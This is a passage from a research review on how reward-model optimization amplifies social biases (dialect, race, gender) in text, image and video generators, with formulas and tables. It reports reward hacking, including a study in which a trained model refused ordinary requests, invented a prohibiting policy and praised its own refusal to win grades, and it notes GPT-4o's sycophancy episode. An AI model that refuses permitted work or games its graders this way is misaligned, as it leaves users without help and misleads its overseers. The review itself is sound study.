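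The comparison with language models is also limited because the companies keep hiring new people into entry-level jobs, which renews the supply of women. Repeated training has no similar source of new variety unless developers add one, so once a dialect becomes rare in the current model's responses, the next round starts from that low share.

Minority views can also disappear without repeated rounds. Xiao and colleagues attribute what they call preference collapse to a lopsided starting model. Suppose judges choose a certain answer over its alternative 70% of the time, but the starting model gives it only 1% of the time. With a weak tilt (β = 1), the optimum raises it to just 2.3%, which largely preserves the starting model's imbalance. With a strong tilt (β = 10), it rises to 98%, which exaggerates the judges' preference and nearly eliminates the alternative.

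Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of responses with two models, of 1.3 and 7 billion parameters, to show that starting models are lopsided in practice. In most pairs, one response was far more probable than the other. The researchers suggest that differences in length may be responsible, since the probability of an exact text shrinks with every added word. This makes the result hard to apply to social groups, because a viewpoint or dialect can appear in very many wordings. A model can give both sides of an issue equally often even if any two particular texts have very different probabilities.

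Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied outputs, so that a fully optimized model would give each answer as often as the reward model's preferences imply. The simplest version made the smaller model's text unusable, so they applied the bonus only to responses that were reasonably likely under the starting model. This reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% to 41% relative to standard training. An exact match would keep a 51-to-49 preference from becoming 88 to 12, but it would still reproduce whatever bias had shaped the judges' original preference.

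## What overoptimization experiments show about the strength of the pressure

An offset of 0.2 standard deviations is a modest problem at 2 nats of KL divergence and a severe one at 50, so its severity depends heavily on how far developers optimize. Several experiments have measured how far one can optimize a model before its answers get worse, which gives some idea of how much pressure a developer has reason to apply.

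### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao and colleagues designed the standard experiment in 2022. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

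As the pressure increased, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let D be the square root of the KL divergence (the paper calls it d, which stands for an offset here). The gain in gold score closely followed

best-of-n: gain = D(a − bD)

reinforcement learning: gain = D(a − b log D)

where a and b are constants for a given reward model and method. The peak is at D = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at D = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

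The two constants probably reflect different kinds of error. Independent normal noise reduces the gain but cannot make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the gold score fell less under the same optimization pressure. The size of the language model mattered less, since the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

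When scores are normally distributed, an offset shifts the log-odds in proportion to D from the start, so social bias can grow the whole time average quality is improving. Stopping at the peak therefore does not rule out group bias.

The formulas also imply that the last part of the climb to the peak adds little gain relative to the bias it adds. At half of the peak's D, which is a quarter of its KL, best-of-n has achieved 75% of its maximum gain and reinforcement learning 85%, but the log-odds have shifted only half as far as at the peak. With an offset of 0.2 and a peak at 10 nats, stopping at 2.5 nats would hold the favored group's share to 61% instead of 71%.

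A KL penalty did not improve this tradeoff in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. It let the model reach a higher proxy reward at a given KL, but the gold score at that KL was no better, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on their training settings, and Lambert writes that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model reached the same training reward at a lower KL when the penalty was stronger. But that reward was based on whether answers to math problems were correct, so the result doesn't show what happens with a flawed reward model. The penalty depends only on how much the probabilities change, and a shift toward a favored dialect can add as little KL as a shift toward better answers.

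### When the gold model makes the same mistake

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. Their gold model had about 120 billion parameters, and for proxies they trained language models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to grade responses from 0 to 9. When the proxies gave a grade directly, every run ended in severe overoptimization. Larger proxies raised the peak and delayed the decline, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

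Proxies that reasoned before grading did not reliably prevent overoptimization, even though the gold score kept rising throughout training. The outputs showed that one model had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a policy that prohibited them, and add a note confirming that its refusal was correct. The gold model gave these answers high grades, and so did GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark, where the refusing model won about 90% of creative writing comparisons against a much stronger one.

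If the gold model shares an error with the proxy, the error shows up as an improvement in the experiment. For example, if both prefer standard English, the gold score would rise as dialect responses disappeared, and a researcher would conclude that quality had improved. This is a realistic worry because Yang found that different reward models tend to match the same demographic groups.

Human labels can show how large such a blind spot is. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) compared single images from a model trained with reinforcement learning with the best of 16 images from the original model, as chosen by a vision-language model. People judged that the trained model's images matched the prompt more often, by 5.5 percentage points. An automatic judge similar to the vision-language model found no difference, because it accepted more of that model's mistakes. A judge similar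 to the reward used in training found a difference about twice as large as people did.

In a smaller example from the original experiment, the best of 10 answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55.

### How much pressure the training data can support

The limit that Aouad and colleagues derived implies that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of training comparisons, whichever is smaller.

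In their theoretical model, all possible responses have independent, normally distributed true quality with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random share p of them relevant. The proof that the gain cannot be larger has two parts:

1. *Pressure.* If one picks a response without any information about quality, its quality R is a normal draw with mean μ, so the average of e^(t(R − μ)) is at most e^(t²σ²/2) for any positive t. By a standard inequality, moving K nats away from this blind choice can raise the average of t(R − μ) to at most K + t²σ²/2. Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K)/σ, which gives the tightest bound, limits the gain to σ√(2K).
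2. *Data.* M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of these are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so picking one of the others gains nothing on average. The most one can gain is therefore the quality of the best relevant response in the data. The highest of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, and allowing for prompts with no relevant response in the data gives a limit of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

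They also constructed datasets on which the gain comes close to σ√(2 log(p√(2M))), given enough data and optimization pressure. Since log(p√(2M)) is less than half of log(2pM), the theory leaves considerable doubt about how many nats a given dataset supports.

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of three sizes on up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by their 70-billion-parameter gold model. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached at any n. These peaks formed nearly straight lines when plotted against √(log M), with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99. With enough noise to change a third of the labels, R² was still about 0.95. The results were similar with an exponential tilt instead of best-of-n.

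This is strong evidence that the benefit of more data grows very slowly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, log M fits almost as well as its square root (0.990 against 0.992), and slightly better when the labels are noisy. The experiment increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons.

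The theory also can't be literally true of these tests. None of the test responses had appeared in the training comparisons, so the second part of the proof would allow no gain. But a real reward model generalizes from the responses it has seen to similar ones, so the theory makes more sense if each "response" in it stands for a class of similar answers.

On the four prompts where Aouad and colleagues plotted the distribution of gold scores, the scores extended further below the average than above it. If proxy rewards have the same shape, offsets may matter more than formulas based on a normal distribution imply, as in the earlier example where scores had a ceiling.

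### A smaller budget for a smaller group

If the same law held separately for each group, optimization would stop helping sooner for a group with fewer comparisons, and a KL budget that suits the majority could be too large for a minority. This is a conjecture, because neither Gao and colleagues nor Aouad and colleagues reported results by group.

The table applies the upper limit to three groups with p = 0.01, a value chosen only for illustration. The useful KL is the point at which the data limit replaces the pressure limit.

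| Comparisons from the group | Useful KL, in nats | Draws needed for best-of-n to reach this KL | Largest possible gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270,000 | 8.6 | About 15,000 | 4.1 |
| 30,000 | 6.4 | About 1,600 | 3.6 |
| 1,500 | 3.4 | About 80 | 2.6 |

Having a ninth of the data lowers the second group's limit by only 2.2 nats, because the limit depends on the logarithm of M. If a developer optimized to 8 nats for everyone, the first group would still be within its limit and the third would be far past it. According to the theory, the extra pressure would not benefit the third group further. A decline would require errors on unfamiliar responses, which are more likely when a group has little data. Meanwhile, with an offset of 0.2 between two dialects in the responses to the third group's prompts, the favored dialect's share would still rise from 63% at 3.4 nats to 69%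 at 8.

Best-of-30 exceeds the useful KL at this value of p only if a group has fewer than about 520 comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of all sizes were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, so a dataset that small would have a more basic problem than overoptimization.

Counting only a group's own comparisons is too pessimistic, because a reward model can apply much of what it learns from one group to another. Mire and colleagues found a 4-point loss of accuracy, which is small for a dialect that they suspect is rare in preference datasets.

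Repeating a group's existing comparisons may not help much. When Gao and colleagues trained on 2,000 comparisons four times, the loss on new pairs was 0.684, compared with 0.686 after a single pass and 0.693 for random guessing. With 8,000 different comparisons, it fell to 0.655. They varied the whole dataset rather than one group's part of it, but the result suggests that oversampling a minority's comparisons helps much less than collecting new ones.

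### Choosing n before quality falls

Khalaf and colleagues developed a way to find the best n from a sample of responses for which both the proxy reward and the true quality are available. Let t(u) be the average true quality of responses at score quantile u. Setting the derivative of the winner's expected quality with respect to n to zero gives

∫ t(u) (1 + n log u) u^(n−1) du = 0

The factor 1 + n log u is positive only when u is above e^(−1/n), which is roughly the top 1/n of scores. The positive and negative weights cancel exactly, so the condition compares the quality of the top 1/n of responses with that of the responses below them. As long as the top responses are better, a larger n improves the result. If they are worse even at small n, it may be best not to select at all.

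They tested this on small proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, using responses and gold scores from a dataset built to study reward model ensembles. When the gold score rose and then fell, their method found the peak. They also tried a softer rule that picks one of the n responses at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely to be picked. In a simulation where the proxy was wrong only about the top 5% of responses, the tuned soft rule gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) later tested soft selection on models that control robots and found that it helped only modestly at n = 75. No single setting was best for both completing tasks and avoiding safety violations.

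Using the same n for everyone can serve a minority badly even if that n is right on average. Suppose group A makes up 90% of users and group B 10%. For both groups, a response's true quality equals its score quantile, except that the top-scoring 0.1% of responses for group A and 5% for group B have a quality of zero.

| n | Quality for group A | Quality for group B | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
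| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 17 | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| 31 | 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.86 |

Group B's answers are best at n = 4 draws, group A's at n = 31, and average quality over all users peaks at n = 17. Between 4 and 17 draws, average quality rises while group B's falls. At 17 draws, which is less than 2 nats of KL divergence, group B gets worse answers than it would with no selection.

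The 5% figure is deliberately extreme, since Gui and colleagues found few declines in quality at ordinary values of n. A developer could avoid the problem by applying the method of Khalaf and colleagues to each group separately, but would need to know which group a user belongs to and have reliable quality ratings for that group. Ratings from a gold model with the same blind spot would lead the developer to choose the wrong n.

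### The pressure developers apply

When selection happens at the time of use, cost keeps the number of draws, n, small. Bhatnagar treats 16 draws as a realistic budget for a service, since each image then costs about 16 times as much. With 16 draws, an offset of 0.2 raises a group's share from 50% to 59%.

In the same study, one image from the model trained with reinforcement learning was correct, on average, as often as the best of about 8 images from the original model, chosen by a perfect judge. The gap was much larger for some prompts. When prompts specified where objects should be, even the best of 32 images from the original model did not match the trained model. The trained model also solved some prompts that the original model failed in 1,024 attempts. If a group's prompts resemble the harder ones, the optimization pressure on them could be far above average.

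Developers have loosened the explicit limits on KL during training. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* that the first work to apply RLHF to language models set a target KL and automatically adjusted the penalty to reach it. Developers now mostly use a small fixed penalty or none, and two recent families of large Chinese models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2 to K3, were trained with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes omitting the penalty as common practice and says this did not cause overoptimization. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) recommends varying the penalty's strength by subject, with a weak penalty or none for mathematics. In *NebulaExp-8B* (2026), removing the penalty lowered the average benchmark score only from 60.24 to 60.07.

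Even when training keeps a penalty, it can be too weak to determine how far the model moves. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) uses penalty weights of 0.001 and 0.0001, which are 20 and 200 times smaller than the one Lamparth and colleagues used. At these weights, how far the model moves depends largely on the length of training and the learning rate.

Most of these examples involve rewards that a program can verify, such as whether the answer to a math problem is correct. Lambert notes that such rewards are much less prone to overoptimization. Checking only the final answer also doesn't favor one dialect over another. But developers also train without a penalty on tasks that require judging quality. *Olmo 3* lists nearly 19,000 general chat prompts among the training data for one of its models. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out of their main runs because it did not improve performance.

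Commercial training has at least once amplified an unwanted trait enough for the public to notice. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o so sycophantic that it affirmed a user who claimed to be a god and a prophet. Lambert suggests that preference data can reinforce such behavior by giving too much weight to being supportive. The case doesn't show how large the KL divergence was, or whether a much smaller bias would have grown as visibly.

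Another technique, periodically replacing the reference model with the current one, increases the pressure by design. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that this gives better results than weakening the penalty. It amounts to the repeated rounds described earlier, in which the tilts multiply. Developers may therefore adopt it because it improves average quality, without noticing that it also compounds a bias.

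Published KL figures are hard to interpret because training software often logs the average per token, while other code sums the KL over all tokens, as Lambert does in his example. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) states that the KL of a whole response is exactly the sum of the expected KLs at each token. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that KL rose from 0.013 to 0.084 in a successful run on grade-school math problems. If 0.084 is a per-token average, the KL for a 200-token answer is about 17 nats, and by the normal formula an offset of 0.2 could raise a group's share from 50% to 76%. If 0.084 is the total for the response, the share would reach only 52%.

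Even when the total is correct, responses can move further for some groups of users than for others. In the earlier example with correlations of 0.7 and 0.6, using the same tilt strength for all prompts moves the noisier group's responses 36% further, measured in nats, than the other group's.

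## Experiments that measure social bias before and after optimization

If optimization amplifies a reward model's group bias, a generator's outputs should shift toward the groups the reward model favors. Most experiments looking for this shift use images or video, where the person shown can change while the prompt stays the same. Fewer experiments use text, and their results are more mixed.

### Race and gender in optimized images

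An image generator starts from random noise, and different noise gives a different picture for the same prompt. *Bias at the End of the Score* left three generators unchanged and adjusted the noise in 100 steps to raise a reward model's score. The prompts named an occupation and a setting, such as a doctor working in a hospital, but never mentioned race or gender, so any change in the person's apparent race or gender was not specified by the prompt.

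The researchers first had to find noise that produced, for example, an Asian woman from the neutral prompt. They aimed for equal numbers of Asian, Black, Latino and White people, but the search often failed. Their classifier labeled 62% of the 1,800 starting images as White and only 4% (78 images) as Latino.

Optimizing with ImageReward changed 84% of the Asian people, 81% of the Black people and 64% of the Latino people to White, according to the classifier. These rates average 76.1%, compared with 89.2% for HPS and 36.2% for CLIP, a general model for matching images with text.

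Some of this drift does not come from learned preferences. Optimizing for a control objective that depends only on the amount of fine detail in an image still turned about 20% of non-White people White, by the same average. The rate was only slightly higher, at 21%, for PickScore, a reward model trained on the choices of people using an image-generation website. For Black people, PickScore's rate was 8%, slightly below the control's 10%.

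These rates leave out the White people who changed race. Combining all the reported transitions with the number of starting images in each group gives the overall composition:

| Objective | White share after raising the score | White share after lowering the score |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | 95% | 52% |
| ImageReward | 90% | 63% |
| CLIP | 67% | 60% |
| Control | 61% | 62% |
| PickScore | 54% | 63% |
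| Aesthetic predictor | 44% | 66% |

Optimizing images does not always shift them toward White people. PickScore and the aesthetic predictor, which scores an image without using the prompt, both shifted them away. With PickScore, this was mainly because 16% of the White people became Black.

The last column comes from runs that reversed the sign of the objective, so each step lowered the score. These runs test another explanation for the drift. The starting noise was chosen through a careful search, so any disturbance might return the picture to what the generator usually draws. If that were the whole explanation, raising and lowering the score would have similar effects, but with HPS they had opposite effects. With ImageReward, lowering the score left the White share about where it started, perhaps because an image can score badly in many ways that don't involve race.

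Optimizing images for ImageReward turned 39% of women into men and 10% of men into women, which cut the share of women from 49% to 35%. HPS changed race the most but left the share of women at 47%. A reward model can therefore have a large effect on one social trait and almost none on another.

PickScore's results show that a score audit can fail to predict the effect of optimization. In the same paper's audit of matched images, PickScore showed a weaker tendency to rank White people highest, yet optimizing against it lowered their share. Average ranks hide which group has the images with the very highest scores, as well as the size of the gaps between groups.

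The pressure in these experiments is much stronger than in ordinary best-of-n sampling. If the exponential tilt described earlier applied here, raising the White share from 62% to 95% with an offset of 0.5 standard deviations would take about 12 nats of KL divergence. Best-of-n reaches that only with more than 300,000 draws. With an offset of 0.2, the same shift would take over 70 nats. Selecting the best of 16 images with HPS should change the composition far less.

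The classifier adds some uncertainty. It uses CLIP to compare each image with portraits of people who reported their own race and gender, then assigns the image to the group it most resembles. HPS and PickScore are fine-tuned from CLIP-based models, so they may share some of the classifier's mistakes. Ordinary misclassification would also affect the control, which limits how much such errors can explain. These errors probably matter most for Latino people, a third of whom were reclassified as White even under the control.

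### Explicit content in images of women and men

In a second experiment, *Bias at the End of the Score* used prompts for full-body photos of women and men in everyday situations, such as eating a pizza or riding a bike. Optimizing with PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexually explicit by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Exposed skin also increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

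The gap could arise even if PickScore rewards explicit images of women and men equally. Suppose, using invented starting rates, that 10% of the images of women and 3% of the images of men would be flagged before optimization, and that the reward model gives flagged images of both the same bonus. A bonus large enough to raise the women's rate to 29% would raise the men's to about 10%, so the increases would be 19 and 7 points. A reward model with no gender bias can therefore enlarge a difference that the generator already has. The result for women is just as harmful either way, but the remedy could differ. Making the reward model treat women and men identically would not help in this example, because it already does.

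The flagged category is also broad. The classifier sorts images into four levels of explicitness, and the researchers counted every image above the lowest level as flagged, including those rated only mildly explicit.

### From preference data to generated video

*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu et al., 2025) traces gender bias from people's choices between images to the reward models trained on those choices, and then to video generators tuned against the reward models.

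The study began with pairs from two public datasets of image comparisons, in which one image showed a man and the other a woman doing the same thing. The judges more often preferred the man for 18 of 26 activities in HPDv2 (p = 0.08) and the woman for 11 of 18 in Pick-a-Pic (p = 0.48). Neither count is far enough from an even split to rule out chance, so the evidence for this first step is the weakest.

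The evidence that fine-tuning on preference data changes a reward model's gender bias is clearer for HPSv2.0 than for PickScore or HPSv2.1. Cai and colleagues generated 100 images for each combination of activity, ethnicity and gender, then scored them against a prompt that left out the gender. CLIP, the model from which all three were fine-tuned, scored women higher by 0.07 standard deviations on average. HPSv2.0, trained on HPDv2, scored men higher by 0.60. PickScore, trained on Pick-a-Pic, scored women higher by 0.12, and HPSv2.1, whose training data is unpublished, scored women higher by 0.10. Neither of these last two averages differs significantly from CLIP's.

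Finally, the researchers tuned one video generator against each reward model separately. They generated ten videos for each of 294 prompts that named an ethnicity and an activity but no gender:

| Reward model used for tuning | Its average preference for men, in standard deviations | Share of men in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | 0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |

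In each case, tuning shifted the videos toward the gender that the reward model favored. The original generator already showed men nine times out of ten, so tuning can reduce or increase this skew, depending on which gender the reward model favors.

The size of a reward model's preference, however, did not predict the size of the shift. HPSv2.0 had by far the largest preference but raised the log-odds of generating a man by only 0.9, while HPSv2.1, with a preference of 0.10, lowered them by 1.8. The share of men had little room to rise, which partly explains the difference but not why HPSv2.1 had such a large effect. A reward model deliberately trained to prefer women, by 0.74 standard deviations, moved the generator slightly less than HPSv2.1 did.

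One possible reason is that the still images used in the audit differ from the video generator's frames, and a reward model's bias may be larger on those frames. HPSv2.1 might also reward a style or type of scene in which the generator usually draws women. The experiment included no neutral objective like the fine-detail control, so some of the movement toward women could also be a side effect of tuning. That side effect is unlikely to be the main cause, because tuning against HPSv2.0 and against a reward model trained to prefer men both increased the share of men. HPSv2.1 appeared nearly neutral on gender in the audit, yet tuning against it changed the gender balance more than anything else in the table.

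Cai and colleagues also compared two pairs of published generators, where other developers had done the tuning. They measured male skew as the number of men minus the number of women, divided by the total. It rose from 0.48 to 0.53 in the first pair (74% to 76% men) and from 0.76 to 0.83 in the second (88% to 92% men). Only the second increase is statistically significant (p = 0.009, against 0.11 for the first).

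The developers of the second pair combined HPSv2.1 with two other models that score how well a video matches its text. Their result therefore does not necessarily contradict the controlled experiment, in which HPSv2.1 alone moved a generator toward women. The result depends on the bias of the combined score, so auditing one component can give even the wrong direction.

### Race in the videos

For prompts that mentioned neither ethnicity nor gender, Cai and colleagues reported that White over-representation rose from 0.77 to 0.78 in the first published pair and fell from 0.69 to 0.64 in the second. The fall is an artifact of how they calculated the measure.

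They define over-representation as a group's share of the videos minus an equal share, which should be one seventh because they distinguish seven ethnic groups. But in their tables, the figures for the groups that appeared add up to zero, which is possible only if the equal share was one divided by the number of groups that appeared. In the second pair, five groups appeared before tuning and four afterwards, so the amount subtracted rose from 20% to 25%. Adding it back gives a White share of 89% both before and after tuning. In the first pair, the same correction gives 97% before and 98% after.

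The correction also resolves a disagreement between the main table and the appendix, which gives the second pair's tuned generator a White over-representation of only 0.56. The appendix figures for that generator cover three groups instead of four, so adding 1/3 back to 0.56 gives 89% again.

In the main table, Black people went from 4 of the 420 videos to none. With numbers this small, the drop could easily be chance, but it illustrates the earlier point that a rare group can disappear while the overall composition hardly changes.

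In the controlled experiment, the corrected White share was 89% before tuning, 87% after tuning with HPSv2.0, 93% with HPSv2.1 and about 88% with PickScore. The change did not always match the reward model's bias. Tuning with HPSv2.1 raised the White share, even though in the audit that model slightly disfavored White people and favored Latino people most. The original generator produced almost no videos of Latino people from neutral prompts, so tuning had almost nothing to reinforce.

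The race results are also less certain than the gender results because the race labels were less reliable. Cai and colleagues labeled the videos by a majority vote of three vision-language models. When they checked 400 videos against human judgments, the vote matched the human majority 99% of the time for gender but only 83% for ethnicity.

### When a trait comes with better answers

All these shifts could occur even if the reward models had no social preferences. For example, if a generator makes better images of White people than of others, a reward model that scores only image quality will select more images of White people.

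*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) tested this mechanism on a trait with no social meaning, whether a response contains the word "AI". The experiment used language models whose responses were better, on average, when they contained the word, and applied best-of-n sampling with four public reward models that do well on benchmarks. When two responses were otherwise similar, all four reward models scored the one without the word higher. Responses with the word still became more common as n grew, because the reward models selected for quality and the better responses more often contained the word.

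The researchers then varied how strongly the word correlated with quality, this time using reward models trained on comparisons of each language model's own responses. The share of responses containing the word rose from 11.0% at n = 1 to 33.2% at n = 16 when the correlation was weak, but did not rise when it was negligible. The second result shows that the selection procedure itself does not favor the word.

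However, "weak" is relative to their main experiment. An offset would have to be about 0.8 standard deviations of the scores to cause the same rise in 16 draws, and most demographic offsets that researchers have measured are smaller. A dialect with a smaller advantage or disadvantage in quality, such as the 0.1 standard deviations considered earlier, would shift much less.

Optimization could plausibly reduce the share of responses in African American English even with a perfectly accurate reward model. Elle found that base language models predict this dialect less well than standard English, so they may also write it less well. If they do, removing a penalty on dialect from the reward model would not restore the original share, because the language model would still write the dialect less well.

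Hahm and colleagues also tested the opposite combination, a biased reward model with an ordinary language model. They fine-tuned two small models on general chat data and confirmed that selection with an unbiased reward model did not make the word more common. They then trained reward models on comparisons in which responses containing the word had usually won, and used them for reinforcement learning. When the answers were judged best during training, the share of responses with the word had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% in one model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other.

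So a bias can spread through either route alone. The second route starts with the first, because the reward models learned to favor the word from comparisons in which it had accompanied better answers, whether or not the judges liked the word itself. When the researchers mixed such comparisons into ordinary preference data, a 5% share was enough for best-of-n to spread the word about as much as with the fully biased dataset. If dialect responses in a preference dataset lose mainly because a language model wrote them badly, a reward model could likewise learn to penalize the dialect itself, even in good responses from a better model.

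Several reward models designed to resist such errors also failed to stop the word from spreading while keeping most of the quality improvement.

### Text from models before and after preference training

For text, the most direct evidence concerns users or people mentioned in the prompt. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) report that standard reinforcement learning improved a model's answers overall but widened the gaps in answer quality between demographic groups. They also assembled about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender.

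The reward model, from the Skywork family, gave the same response a higher score when the prompt named a white or male person. This bonus was larger for responses that the language model had written for those prompts, so training on it can make the model answer the two versions of a prompt differently. A uniform bonus would cancel out. As with the benefit gaps calculated earlier, every group may still have gained.

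Other studies compare models at successive stages of training, and they show how easily a reward model could be blamed for a disparity that arose earlier. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) tested language models on transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word for another to guess. The models had to guess the word from conversations between American, Indian or Nigerian speakers of English. Before any fine-tuning, accuracy was about 5% for Llama 2 and 8% for Mistral, and it differed by about 1 percentage point between dialects. After the full training process, the difference was as much as 17.1 points.

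Most of the accuracy gap between dialects appeared during supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers without using a reward model. That step raised Mistral's accuracy by 29 points for American speakers, 20 for Nigerian speakers and 15 for Indian speakers. The later preference training changed the results much less, although it significantly improved one model's accuracy for American speakers. The tiny initial gap is misleading, because models that fail on more than 90% of the conversations have little room to perform differently across dialects.

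A study of attitudes toward gender minorities makes it possible to separate the two steps more fully. Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2024), in *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, gave 16 models the beginnings of sentences such as "Alex is genderfluid and" and let them continue. A classifier then judged whether each continuation portrayed the person negatively. The table gives the percentage of negative continuations for transgender, nonbinary and other gender-diverse people minus the percentage for women and men:

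| Starting model | No fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning only | Supervised, then preference training | Preference training only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 14.7 | 10.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 15.5 | 8.0 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 13.6 | 6.8 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 13.1 | 9.5 |

Preference training after supervised fine-tuning widened the gap by 0.2 to 3.4 points. When applied directly to the original models, it narrowed the gap clearly in two cases, left it almost unchanged in one and more than doubled it in Llama 13B. All the models learned from the same preference datasets, so the effect depended heavily on the starting model. The researchers used direct preference optimization, which has no separate reward model whose bias could be compared with these changes.

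The result also depends on which portrayals the classifier rates as negative. It gave a strongly negative rating to one continuation in which the character is afraid of being fired if her bosses find out that she is bigender. This story of hardship is stereotyped but not hostile to her. Ovalle and colleagues found that social rejection, hardship and sexual content were the most common themes in the continuations that had become much more negative.

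### Where training left a bias unchanged

Two studies found biases that preference training barely changed. Ryan and colleagues collected 554 questions from Reddit that ask people to name a country, such as which has the best flag, and had a reward model called Starling score answers naming each of 181 countries. On average, it rated the United States above 99.4% of the others. Its ranking also closely matched American opinion polls, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for a 2017 survey. Yet the language model trained against Starling did not end up with this ranking, and its preferences resembled those of other models built on Mistral, including ones never trained against Starling.

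The researchers' explanation is that questions about countries rarely or never came up during training, so Starling had few or no responses on that subject to score. A bias found in an audit poses little risk if the training prompts never trigger it, though it could still matter if a developer used the same reward model for best-of-n sampling on users' questions.

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, measured what a model associates with speakers of African American English. They inserted tweets in the dialect, and versions with the same meaning in standard English, into sentences such as "A person who says ... is" and recorded the probability of continuing with words like "brilliant". A word's association score is the average logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities after the dialect and standard English versions. Because the sentences never mention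 race, the test can detect a bias that doesn't appear in a model's answers to direct questions.

The researchers applied three kinds of preference training to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, one of which used a separate reward model. None of them changed the overall pattern much. Both before and after training, the model associated dialect speakers with very favorable and very unfavorable traits, and speakers of standard English with neutral ones. Direct preference optimization raised the scores for personality traits by an average of 0.175, which makes a trait about 19% more likely to follow dialect than before, relative to standard English. But the increase was nearly the same for every trait (standard deviation 0.031), so the dialect did not become linked to better or worse traits than before.

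Supervised fine-tuning beforehand made the scores even harder to change, with an average increase of only 0.053 for personality traits. In many settings, the dialect remained more strongly associated with less prestigious occupations, regardless of the preference dataset.

These results do not contradict the theory of amplification. The training data came from conversations about being helpful and harmless, which seldom ask a model to judge someone by their dialect. The test also measures how a model describes dialect speakers, whereas the offsets that Mire and colleagues found affect whether a response in the dialect scores higher than the alternatives. A penalty on dialect responses would most directly affect how often a model writes in the dialect, which Barnhart and colleagues did not measure before and after training.

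### Measuring the growth of a bias

The theory predicts how fast a bias should grow with optimization pressure, but few experiments test this by varying the pressure. Most compare one model before training with one model after it. The best evidence on growth comes from best-of-n sampling experiments on traits unrelated to social groups, such as sycophancy (Shapira and colleagues) and the word "AI" (Hahm and colleagues).

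Formatting provides another example. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) used four reward models to select among responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Bold text and lists became more common with all four as the number of responses to choose from increased. For a reward model trained on data with a planted preference for both, the share of responses with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. An offset of 0.2 standard deviations would produce about the same increase in bold text in 16 draws. But people may prefer some of this formatting, so some of the increase may not be an error.

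A similar test for dialect would require no training. Researchers could ask dialect speakers to write answers to ordinary chatbot prompts in both dialects, mix the answers in equal numbers, and let a reward model choose the best of 4, 16 or 100. Selecting from the same answers by the speakers' own quality ratings would control for quality, as described earlier. If the dialects are equally good and the reward model penalizes one of them by 0.2 standard deviations, the earlier figures imply that its share of the selected answers would fall from 50% to 41% at n = 16 and 38% at n = 100. A few hundred prompts would be enough to detect the first drop, but testing the predicted rate of growth would take several thousand, because it requires measuring the further drop of only 3 points.

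## Shrinkage toward a prior estimate

If noise pushes a reward model's highest scores too high, a natural remedy is to lower them by the amount that noise usually adds. Smith and Winkler recommended this as the answer to the optimizer's curse. Their method, shrinkage, replaces each score with a weighted average of the score and a prior mean, which is the quality one would expect of a response before scoring it:

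shrunk score = λ × score + (1 − λ) × prior mean

The weight λ is the reliability, the share of the variance in scores that reflects true quality. The formula gives the response's expected quality if quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, with no score offset:

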